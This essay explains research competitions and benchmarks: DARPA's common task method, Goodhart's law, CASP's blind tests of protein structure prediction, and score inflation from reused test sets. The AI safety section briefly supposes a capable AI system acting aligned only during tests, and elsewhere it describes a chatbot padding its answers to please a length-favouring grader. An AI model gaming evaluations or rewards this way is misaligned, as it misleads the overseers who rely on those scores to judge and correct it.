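# When benchmark competitions help or distort safety research

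## What research competitions are and how they can help or mislead

A research competition is an event, held on set dates, in which several teams attempt the same problems under common rules and the organisers rank the results. Scientists run competitions to find out which of many rival methods works best and to attract people to a problem that needs more of them. They are common in computing and in parts of biology and engineering. Researchers in language technology usually call them "shared tasks", and *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counted 67 of them at three conferences in 2020.

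A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and anyone can use it at any time. Benchmarks began as a way to compare computer hardware before buying it, according to *More than Marketing?* (2024). In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a machine learning benchmark: a problem to learn, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard. One of their examples is MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Programs now read about 99.87% of the digits correctly, so the benchmark has little left to measure. Researchers keep using the problems from many competitions as benchmarks for years after the event.

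A prize contest pays for a stated result and doesn't need to rank entrants. In 1714 the British Board of Longitude offered a prize for a way to determine a ship's longitude at sea. The winner was John Harrison, an obscure carpenter and clockmaker who invented the marine chronometer (Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023, in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*). A contest can also combine a prize with a leaderboard, as Netflix's million-dollar contest for predicting users' film ratings did. Netflix never put the winning algorithm into service.

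### The common task method

Most competitions in AI follow a pattern that the US government set in speech and language research in the 1980s. Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, begins the history with a 1966 committee led by John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive. The committee reported that machine translation was not very good, and US funding for it went to zero for more than twenty years. Three years later Pierce criticized speech recognition research. He wrote that the typical researcher builds an elaborate system that "either does very little or flops in an obscure way", and that the field lives on glamour and deceit. DARPA, the US defence research agency, then started a project on speech understanding but ended it after three years as a failure. According to Liberman, the United States funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from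 1975 to 1986.

Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a programme that could withstand Pierce's criticism. DARPA would publish a detailed task definition and an evaluation plan before any work began. A neutral body, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), would write the scoring software and give it to everyone. All teams would get the same data for training and practice tests, and the bureau would hold back further data for periodic public evaluations. When the results came out, each team would have to explain its methods to the sponsor and its rivals. Liberman calls this the common task method; other writers call it the "common task framework".

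The bureau's own record, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988), shows that the first tests were rough. In March 1987 the research company BBN tested its recogniser on 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon University tested its recogniser on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers. The teams had not yet agreed on a scoring program. By June 1988 they had one program and one set of 300 unused sentences from twelve speakers, and the bureau was keeping more recordings for later. Researchers had also noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers appeared in other recordings that a team might train on, so they drew up a standard training set without those speakers.

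Some researchers hated it. Liberman passes on one complaint that it was like being back in first grade, with constant tests. But he gives three reasons why it worked. Sponsors could see progress, so they began funding the work and kept funding it. Automatic scoring let teams measure every small change for themselves, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Shared data and methods also created a community, which even groups without DARPA money joined. None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at the field's main conference in 2010 used published data and published evaluation methods.

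The method is still spreading. *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (2025) argues for bringing it, including its withheld test sets, to disciplines that lack a common standard.

### What a change in score contains

Suppose a team scores higher this year than last. The organisers care about the target, meaning the real ability that they want to improve. The score also depends on artefacts, which are features of the test that raise it without improving the target, and on luck. As a rough sum:

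ΔS = ΔT + ΔA + Δε

where S is the score, T the target, A the contribution of artefacts and ε chance. The sum is a simplification, since a trick may pay off only for a system that is already good. It extends the model in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), in which a measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. Splitting the discrepancy in two separates what entrants can learn to exploit from what merely fluctuates.

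The early speech tests had both simple and subtle artefacts. Pallett admits that the "random" choice of sentences was typically the first 25 on each speaker's tape. People tend to read more carefully at the start of a recording session than towards the end, so a recogniser would look better on those sentences than on the rest of the tape.

The subtle problem was in the scoring program. It aligned a recogniser's output with the correct sentence in whichever way gave the lowest penalty, and so counted many errors as milder ones. Pallett cites a simulation by Hunt of a very bad recogniser that added one spurious word for every real one, an insertion rate of 100%. The program reported an insertion rate of 73.2%, and a rate of dropped words of 0.16% when the true figure was 26.9%. For a good recogniser the program was almost exact (2.46% insertions against a true 2.54%). A team that went from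 bad to good would therefore have improved by more than its error counts showed, making ΔA negative.

The effect of chance on a score is easier to estimate. If a system gets a share p of sentences right in the long run, its score on n independent sentences will typically differ from p by about √(p(1−p)/n). For a system that is right 70% of the time, the typical difference is 4.6 percentage points on 100 sentences and 2.6 on 300. The variation in the DARPA tests was probably larger, because 25 sentences from one speaker are not independent of each other.

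### Help, distortion and the missing comparison

A competition helps research when it produces more progress on its target than the same effort would have produced without it. The same competition can easily also distort research, by drawing effort to artefacts of the benchmark or away from better questions.

The benefits and harms of competitions are both hard to prove, because we can't see how a field would have developed without them. Speech recognition improved enormously in the thirty years after Wayne's programme began, but computers also got cheaper, text moved online and statistical methods advanced. Liberman names all of these as causes and still thinks the change in research culture was probably the most important. He may be right, but we can't test this. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay mostly favourable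 to benchmarks, still calls their success "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

Funding also complicates the comparison. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won American funding in the mid-1980s. If so, the largest effect of the tests was to secure money for research that would otherwise not have happened. That is a benefit, but it is different from making a given amount of work more productive, and a field that already has funding should not expect the same benefit.

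The best general argument for competitions is that they remove a bias in how researchers evaluate their own work. Researchers who choose their own data and metric tend to make their own method look better than it is, even when they are honest. Stolovitzky and colleagues call this the "self-assessment trap". A competition avoids it by having outsiders rank methods on hidden answers, though this may introduce other problems.

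The evidence that competitions distort research is mostly testimony, because the main harm is work that nobody did. Church helped to lead the turn to evaluation in language research, and later worried that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard". Church wrote that the reformers had wanted a seat at the table, and "now there is no longer much room for anything else". Older researchers interviewed in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a time when DARPA asked for no deliverables. One of them dated the demand for metrics to Anthony Tether, who became the agency's director in 2001. In *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, Zaghouani (2026) describes one laboratory that entered many shared tasks between 2023 and 2025 and got many papers of uneven depth. In Zaghouani's view, a student who adapts the same language model to eight tasks in a year learns some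 engineering but does not come to understand any one problem.

Recollections like these can show how the harm might work, but not what would have happened otherwise. Zaghouani also describes a benefit that scores don't measure. In CheckThat!, a series of fact-checking competitions, annotators kept disagreeing about which claims were worth checking. Some meant important claims, others meant verifiable ones, and others meant claims that people were likely to believe. Teams had to argue this out because they needed a common answer key, and Zaghouani doubts that they would have done so without one.

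The public record of a competition is also incomplete. Parra Escartín and colleagues warn that teams may withdraw when they expect to rank badly, and that those who stay may report only what worked. Other researchers then don't learn which approaches failed.

### Goodhart's law, overfitting and construct validity

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it as a means of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces how Keith Hoskin reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Height correlates with basketball skill, but the team will end up with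 some tall people who play badly.

How much harm this does depends on the shape of the discrepancy. Take a measure M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ an independent discrepancy, both with mean zero. If both follow the normal bell curve, the expected goal for an entrant who scores m is

m · σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(ξ))

where σ² stands for variance. With equal variances, half of any lead in the score is real. Picking the top scorer is then still the right thing to do, though the winner will disappoint. It is another matter when the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal, so that very large discrepancies are more common than very large abilities. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that among the highest scorers the relation can then reverse: the higher the score, the worse the entrant.

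*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can fail. The basketball team is an example of "regressional" failure, in which the measure is only imperfectly correlated with the goal. In "extremal" failure, the correlation holds in the ordinary range but breaks outside it, as it might for someone so tall that running is difficult. In "causal" failure, raising the measure does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with a program that grades a chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Informative answers tend to be long, so the grader learns to favour length, and the chatbot learns to write longer answers that are no better. In "adversarial" failure, someone or something manipulates the measure on purpose.

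Overfitting means fitting a method to particular test problems, so that its score overstates its performance on new ones. For example, a team that knows none of the answers to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions could submit a thousand sets of random answers and keep the best. The average set would have 50 correct answers, but the best would have about 66. On 100 new questions, the team would get about 50 right again. This can happen without cheating in the ordinary sense, and a team that tests its method every hour on the same sentences faces a milder form of the same risk.

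Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet, a competition in which programs name the object in a photograph. A program had five guesses per picture and scored if any of them matched the official label. For a picture of a dog sitting in a street, with the label "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earned full marks. The guesses "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" earned nothing, although a program that gave them had plainly recognized more of the scene. Testing on new photographs would expose a program that had overfitted to the old ones, but it would not fix this problem, because the same rule would score them.

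### Three records, and the pull on AI safety

Boolean satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Researchers enter their solvers for this problem in the SAT Competition. A "yes" is easy to check because a simple program can put the solver's values into the formula.

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and for about fifty years nobody could reliably predict the shape from the chain. Every two years since 1994, teams have tried to predict these shapes in CASP, a competition in which only the organisers know the true structures.

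In robotics, DARPA held public challenges in which driverless vehicles, and later disaster-response robots, had to complete a course. Spectators could see who finished, but each team had only a few runs, so the results depended a lot on luck.

AI safety researchers would like a record of this kind for two problems, alignment and formal verification. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee and when nobody is checking. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every allowed input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. For example, one might prove that no slight change in pixel brightness can make a program misread a particular image of a stop sign.

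Safety research today shares some difficulties with speech research in 1985. Sponsors struggle to judge progress, developers often grade their own systems, and people use the same words for different things. A shared problem with an outside referee would address all three. It might also bring in new people. Stolovitzky and colleagues report that when physicists put a problem about the Higgs boson on the competition site Kaggle, none of the top ten entrants was a particle physicist.

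Verification suits competitions better than alignment does, because others can check a proof. The main doubt is about construct validity, or whether the property being proved is the one that matters. Alignment is harder to score. A speech recogniser's output could be checked against a transcript, but there is no comparable record of what an AI system intends. A capable system might also work out what a test rewards and behave that way only during the test, which would be the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not study that case because its models were too weak to attempt it, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

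## How blind tests guided protein structure prediction

Biologists want to know a protein's shape because it largely determines what the protein does. They can find the shape by experiment, for example by scattering X-rays off a crystal of the protein, but this can take months or years. Reading the protein's sequence, the order of the amino acids in its chain, is much easier. A program that computed the shape from the sequence would save much laboratory work.

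Designers who test a structure prediction program on proteins with known shapes may overfit the program to those proteins. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) avoids this with a blind test, in which entrants cannot know the answers when they submit their predictions. John Moult of the University of Maryland and Krzysztof Fidelis of the University of California, Davis, founded the competition.

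### One round of CASP

CASP (2026) describes the seventeenth round, which started in spring 2026. The organisers asked laboratories for structures they had just solved or expected to solve by September. A laboratory can offer a structure through a web form or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of structures found by experiment. The PDB currently holds such entries back for about eight weeks. Until the prediction phase ends, the laboratory must not publish anything about the structure, including in preprints or conference material. In return, it can co-author a paper in the journal issue about the round. CASP collected about 1,300 test structures in this way over its first sixteen rounds.

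From late April to the end of July, the organisers release the sequences on working days, a few at a time. Some entrants are research groups, whose members can use their own judgement, and others are servers, which are programs that work without human help. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, servers have 72 hours per protein and human groups usually have two weeks. Each team may submit up to five predicted structures, which CASP calls models, and marks one as its first choice.

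Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. Assessors can't enter the part of the competition they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. The assessors can add new metrics, but where possible they also apply the previous round's, so that readers can see what difference the change made. Each team has to describe its methods in an abstract. A team that sends none gets no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the closing conference. The organisers put all predictions and scores online, and a scientific journal publishes the assessments.

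The National Bureau of Standards had to make recordings for the DARPA speech tests and keep them hidden, whereas CASP gets its hidden answers with little extra work because laboratories solve the structures for their own reasons. However, the organisers can only test what laboratories happen to be working on. They also now ask for proteins on which AlphaFold3, a leading prediction program, struggles. The difficulty of the test therefore changes from one round to the next, and a lower average score does not necessarily mean that methods have got worse.

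### How the main score works

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". It measures what percentage of the protein's α-carbons lie close to their true positions, as UVA Research Computing's *CASP Competitions* explains. Each amino acid in the chain, or "residue", has one α-carbon, so these atoms trace the protein's backbone. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and counts the residues that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

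GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a model of a 200-residue protein places 90 residues within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, 140 within 2, 170 within 4 and 190 within 8, the percentages are 45, 70, 85 and 95. GDT_TS is their average, 73.75.

A more traditional measure, the root mean square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared error across residues, so a few large errors can dominate it. If 190 of the 200 residues are half an ångström off and the last ten, a loose tail, are 30 ångströms off, the RMSD in that alignment is 6.7 ångströms, which makes the model look bad. Its GDT_TS is still 95, because the tail lowers the score by only its 5% share of the residues. GDT_TS is therefore the better measure for mediocre models with some good parts, which were common for most of CASP's history.

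In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain that a score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. A score around 90 means the model is about as close to the experimental structure as one can expect, because experiments have errors too.

CASP ranks groups by adding up their z-scores across proteins. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a group scored above or below the average on a protein. CASP's *TS Analysis* ranks groups this way using GDT_TS. The sum shows who won, but we need the raw scores to tell whether the field improved, because the average moves with the field.

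### The record from 1994 to 2026

In the early rounds, the assessors mostly asked whether the methods were useful at all. The best models relied on templates, which are known structures of related proteins that a team could start from. Template-based models improved a lot in the first ten years. According to CASP's history of its results, the first reasonable model built without a template came in the fourth round, in 2000. For years afterwards, success without templates was mostly limited to small proteins of 120 residues or fewer.

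Then progress slowed. Template-based models improved less in the ten years before 2014 than they did between 2014 and 2016. *More Than 25 Years of Competition and Collaboration Advance the Prediction* (2021), from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds CASP, gives a more positive account. It reports that average accuracy rose in every round, though those rises could be small.

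Much of the new progress, especially on proteins without templates, came from contact prediction, which compares versions of the same protein from many species. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together are therefore likely to be neighbours, and a program can work out the protein's shape from enough pairs of neighbours. Researchers proposed this in 1994, and CASP opened a category for it in 1996. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that, after some early gains, the methods made no significant progress from 2000 to 2014. Only about 20% of their most confident long-range contact predictions were correct.

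Better statistical methods ended the standstill. According to CASP, the best group's precision rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, raised precision to 70% in 2018. That year the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold and did better than any other group. The best models for proteins without templates averaged a GDT_TS of 65.7, up from 52.9 in 2016.

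The breakthrough came in the 2020 round, when DeepMind's new version, AlphaFold2, produced models competitive with experiment for about two thirds of the test cases. The trend line for the best models fell from a GDT_TS of about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest. Other groups beat AlphaFold2 on only four proteins. For one protein with a very low score, the best models agreed better with the raw laboratory data than the official structure used for scoring did, so the official structure was itself a source of error.

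Predictions of complexes, which are several protein chains bound together, improved next. In the 2022 round, the accuracy of the predicted contact surfaces between chains almost doubled from the previous round.

The 2024 round is the latest with published assessments. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports 110 groups, 101 test structures and over 128,000 submissions. Predictions of single proteins hardly improved, probably because most were already as close to the experimental structures as they could get. Predictions of complexes improved slightly, though the assessor thought part of the gain came from an easier set of test problems.

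CASP had registered 269 groups by the middle of its 2026 season. Predictions closed on September 11, and the conference opened in Rome on November 30. The first results to reach the press came from one of the winners, the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a story for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, report that the center's joint team with Nankai University took several first places, including for single proteins and for immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and then selects among their models. The story gives ranks but no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show whether the field has left the 2024 plateau.

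CASP's funding is modest and looks less secure than its reputation. NIH lists a grant of $638,990 for 2023 in *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, with a project period that ended on May 31, 2025. The 2026 round took place anyway, and CASP's website still lists NIGMS, part of NIH, as its sponsor, but it is unclear whether NIGMS has renewed the grant.

### Did CASP cause the advance?

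Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that CASP made the critical contribution to AlphaFold by mobilising a whole research community with a clear problem and consistent evaluation.

CASP held blind tests throughout the decade from 2004 to 2014, but accuracy barely improved, so regular testing was not enough. Databases of protein sequences grew enormously between 2000 and 2014, yet contact prediction did not improve until researchers found better ways to analyse the sequences, which is evidence that data alone did not make the difference either.

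RNA, which also folds from a chain into a shape, is the best comparison we have. RNA researchers had their own structure prediction challenges, RNA-Puzzles, and CASP added an RNA category in 2022. Although entrants had AlphaFold2 as an example, almost all RNA models in 2024 were poor when no related structure was available, and deep learning did no better than traditional methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a lack of training data. The PDB released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. By contrast, DeepMind could train AlphaFold on 50 years of laboratory results, roughly 170,000 protein structures according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind disbands its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold team*.

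This isn't a clean experiment, since RNA may be harder to predict and its category in CASP is young. Still, it suggests that blind tests and deep learning would not have produced AlphaFold without the PDB. Databases also matter during prediction. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, a new benchmark by Zheng and colleagues (2026), general AI agents that write and run code predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much worse without it.

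The role of DeepMind's resources is harder to judge. Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit the company with unparalleled expertise in deep learning and a larger team than a typical academic group has, but they are unsure whether academic groups could have matched its computing power. They add that all the other entrants together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but had split them among many small rival groups. They blame this division on the funding system, particularly in the United States. CASP did not create the division, but a competition that ranks each group separately does little to discourage it.

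CASP may also have steered some effort in the wrong direction. In 2008 its organisers added a refinement category, in which teams try to improve a finished model, typically by simulating the physical forces between atoms. They added it because they believed that only such methods could reach atomic accuracy. That belief proved wrong in 2020, when AlphaFold2 reached atomic accuracy directly and no refined model came close. Only four refinement methods improved on their starting models on average. We can't know what those researchers would have done without the category.

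CASP probably helps good methods spread faster. Twenty-six contact prediction methods in 2016 beat the best method of 2014. DeepMind did not publish the details of its 2018 system until months after the conference and released no code, yet by 2020 other groups had clearly overtaken that system, and even automatic servers had about caught up with it. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that DeepMind's 2018 methods also built directly on work from the CASP community, while its 2020 advances were largely its own. Scientists would have read each other's papers without CASP, but they can use its public ranking to decide which to read first.

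CASP probably also helped to bring DeepMind into the field. In Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Moult said that the company chose a problem on which it could clearly show whether it had succeeded, "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". Moult has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is plausible, because a company with no record in biology had good reason to choose a problem where a trusted outside group judged the results.

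Because CASP assessed AlphaFold2 independently, nobody had to take DeepMind's word for its accuracy when it won. Some researchers have claimed that deep learning has solved structure prediction for RNA and DNA, but CASP points out that its 2024 round and a later Kaggle contest showed otherwise. Without blind tests, that claim might have seemed as credible as DeepMind's.

The PDB and deep learning look indispensable to the advance in protein structure prediction. CASP looks less critical, because a company that had the PDB and deep learning could have tested its model by training only on structures published before a certain date and predicting later ones. CASP probably made the advance come sooner, though it is unclear how much sooner, and it certainly made the result easier to believe.

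### What the score left out

GDT_TS compares the predicted backbone of one protein chain with one experimental structure. In cells, most proteins work together with other molecules, and many change shape as they work. A method could therefore get a top score and still not give biologists the answer they need. One of AlphaFold2's lowest scores in 2020 was for a piece of a bacterial flagellum, the tail a bacterium swims with. The piece is one of 52 interlocking chains and its neighbours largely determine its shape, but entrants had received only the single chain.

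CASP has responded by adding categories. Protein complexes got their own in the 2010s. Assessors have scored these predictions on several metrics, and the 2024 ranking in CASP's *Multimer Predictions Analysis* adds up z-scores from six. In 2022 the organisers added pilot categories for RNA, proteins that take several shapes, and ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein).

Results in the newer categories show that much of the field was not yet "solved". In 2024, assessors counted five partial successes among ten molecules with more than one shape, and only one of the five included an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. Antibodies bound to their targets also remained difficult to predict, probably because the two did not evolve together and so left no matching mutations to analyse.

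The ligand results also depend on the threshold for success. Computational researchers usually count a predicted ligand position as correct if its RMSD is below 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that chemists choosing which compound to make next would accept this threshold, and suggest 1 ångström. AlphaFold3, which the organisers ran as a control, beat all the entrants with a median RMSD just above 1 ångström. It would clearly succeed by the first standard, but only about half of its predictions would meet the second. The test was also fairly easy, since it mostly used well-known drug targets with similar structures in the PDB. Teams did badly at predicting how strongly each ligand binds, which drug designers also need to know, and they did no better after the organisers gave them the correct structures.

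Good CASP scores did not always mean that a program would work well in practice. One category tests programs that estimate a model's accuracy without seeing the experimental structure. For years the best of them could pick a model within about 10 GDT_TS points of the best one available, which seemed accurate enough to be useful. In 2020, to help with the pandemic, the CASP community modelled ten proteins of the new coronavirus whose structures were unknown. The accuracy programs disagreed about which models were best. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's models proved by far the most accurate, but only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. One likely reason is that many programs favoured models that resembled the others, which works well when most entrants are about equally good but not when one is far ahead. Kryshtafovych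 and colleagues concluded that CASP should carefully reconsider how it assesses this category.

The 2026 round moved further towards unsolved problems. The organisers gave immune complexes their own category. They also changed how they released targets, at first giving only the protein sequences and not the number of copies of each chain in the complex, because biologists often don't know this number. They supplied the numbers in a second stage so that the assessors could compare results with and without them.

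In summer 2026 the press reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group did some of the work that AlphaFold built on, told Scientific American, "I'd do exactly the same." Moult was not surprised and doubted that the move would hold the field back, because other groups now develop AlphaFold's methods themselves, but listed changing shapes and binding among the problems that remain open. The clean test that helped attract DeepMind also gave the company a natural point to leave once it had achieved a top score.

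### Weekly tests with CAMEO

CASP runs only every two years, so CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn) fills the gap with a blind test every week. The PDB publishes the sequences of new structures shortly before the structures themselves. *CAMEO* describes how the system automatically sends these sequences to prediction servers, collects their models and scores them once the structures are out. Developers get feedback within weeks, on many more proteins than CASP can offer in a year. But CAMEO tests only servers, and it has no assessors to examine the models for what the scores miss.

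CAMEO's rankings can also depend heavily on how missing answers are treated. One archived table covers 141 proteins and scores models by lDDT, a measure from 0 to 100 that compares distances between nearby atoms. A server called SAIS-Fold returned models for only 23 of the proteins. Its average was 88.3 on those 23, the highest in the table, but 14.4 if each missing model counts as zero. OpenComplex returned models for 137 proteins and averaged 85.6 on those, or 83.1 with missing models counted as zero. CAMEO prints both averages, so users can see whether a server is accurate, reliable or both. It also lists response times. SWISS-MODEL scored 77.0 over all 141 proteins and took less than eight minutes on average, while OpenComplex took more than fifteen hours.

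The steady supply of new proteins matters more now that general AI models can attempt the task. A recent benchmark gave such models the problems from early CASP rounds, and they beat the best automatic methods of the time. But those structures have been public for decades, so the old problems are no longer a blind test for a model trained on the PDB. Ouyang notes in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that many people suspect the models of having memorised the structures.

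## How repeated use of a test inflates scores and concentrates research

CASP gets new proteins for every round, but most fields have no steady supply of new questions. Machine learning researchers usually test their programs on the same questions for years. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on a single ImageNet test set of 50,000 images. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. This reuse can raise scores without improving what the test is meant to measure, and it can draw a whole field towards the methods that do well on one test.

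### The best of many tries

Suppose a team has k programs that are all equally good, so that each answers a share p of questions correctly in the long run. The team runs all of them on the same n questions and reports only the highest score. Each score differs from p by luck, and the team has picked the luckiest one. On average, the reported score exceeds p by at most about

√(2 ln(k) · p(1−p) / n)

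With p = 0.8, n = 1,000 and k = 100, this is about 3.8 percentage points. The team could report nearly 84% even though none of its programs is better than 80%. The same happens if a hundred teams submit one program each and readers hear only about the winner.

The limit rises slowly with the number of tries, because the formula contains only the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 tries to 10,000 raises the limit from 3.8 points to 5.4. Test size matters more. With 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the limit for 100 tries falls from 3.8 points to about 1.2.

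The inflation is also smaller when the programs make the same mistakes, since they are then lucky or unlucky together. If the scores of every pair of programs have a correlation of 0.75, the limit falls by half. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models trained for the same benchmark often give very similar answers.

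### What a leaderboard gives away

This calculation assumes that the team builds all its programs before seeing any scores. A team that sees each score before designing the next program can inflate its result much more.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on a contest with yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question as most of the kept sets do. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n questions, the inflation grows with √(k/n), much faster than the inflation from picking the best single submission. On 4,000 questions, an entrant who has learned nothing about the task would reach about 61% after a thousand random submissions, whereas the best of those submissions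 would score about 53%.

Kaggle protects its final results by splitting the test set. During a contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part. The other part determines the winners, and nobody sees those scores until the contest ends. The public leaderboard can still mislead people, so Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, compares the score of each new submission with the team's best score so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the team's old best score. With a margin of one percentage point, a team can see only about 100 improvements, no matter how often it submits, so it can't collect the thousands of small hints that the attack needs.

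Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even against an entrant who is trying to cheat. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), so there may be room for a better method. Because a good margin is hard to choose in advance in practice, they offer a version that sets it from the data, at roughly the difference that luck would typically produce between the two submissions.

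They tried this version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Among the top ten in the final ranking, only the entrants in sixth and eighth place swapped positions. The Ladder therefore did little harm to honest entrants in that contest, although there was little overfitting for it to prevent. The method is weaker when one entrant uses many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

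### Less overfitting than researchers feared

Such attacks show what could happen, but most researchers aren't trying to extract the answers. The usual view was still pessimistic in 2014, when *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence of the problem, saying they frequently revealed significant overfitting. Two studies from 2019 tested this view and mostly contradicted it.

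Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 images from Flickr, the photo site the original organisers had used, and kept to photos from a similar period. They hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform and gave them the original instructions. Then they tested about a decade's worth of published classifiers on the new images.

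Every program did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, which looks like severe overfitting. Picking the luckiest program can't explain such a drop, because on 50,000 images even the best of 10,000 equally good programs would gain less than one point by luck. Feedback from repeated testing could explain it in principle.

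But the later programs lost less accuracy on the new images than the earlier ones did. If feedback were the cause, they should have lost more, because researchers had developed them after more rounds of testing on the old images. Each point of progress on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. AlexNet, the neural network that made ImageNet famous in 2012, was 26.4 points behind the best program on the old ImageNet images and 28.2 points behind it on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the candidate images, they got the original scores back almost exactly. A small amount of overfitting is still possible, since harder images may also widen the gaps between programs and so hide it.

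Kaggle usually splits its test questions at random into public and hidden parts, so neither part should be harder and comparing scores on them is a cleaner test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared these scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or the split was not properly random. One used brain recordings from only seven people.

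The teams with the best submissions had probably adapted most to the public questions. Even so, in the four largest contests, the top tenth of submissions had gaps of about one point at most. These gaps were often larger than chance alone would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting.

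Several things could explain why the damage was so small. Programs resemble each other. Overfitting is also harder when a question has many possible answers, as in ImageNet, than when it has two. Blum and Hardt also point out that researchers who only check whether a new program clearly beats the old one are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

Newer studies have found similar results, at least for ordinary tuning. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as how fast it learns. They compared the version that did best on separate validation data with the version that did best on the test. On CIFAR-10 these were the same version in almost half of the runs. In 20 of 24 cases across the three benchmarks they discuss most closely, choosing on the test raised a model's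 score by less than the normal variation between runs. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined existing records of tuning runs and found no harmful overtuning in about 60% of them.

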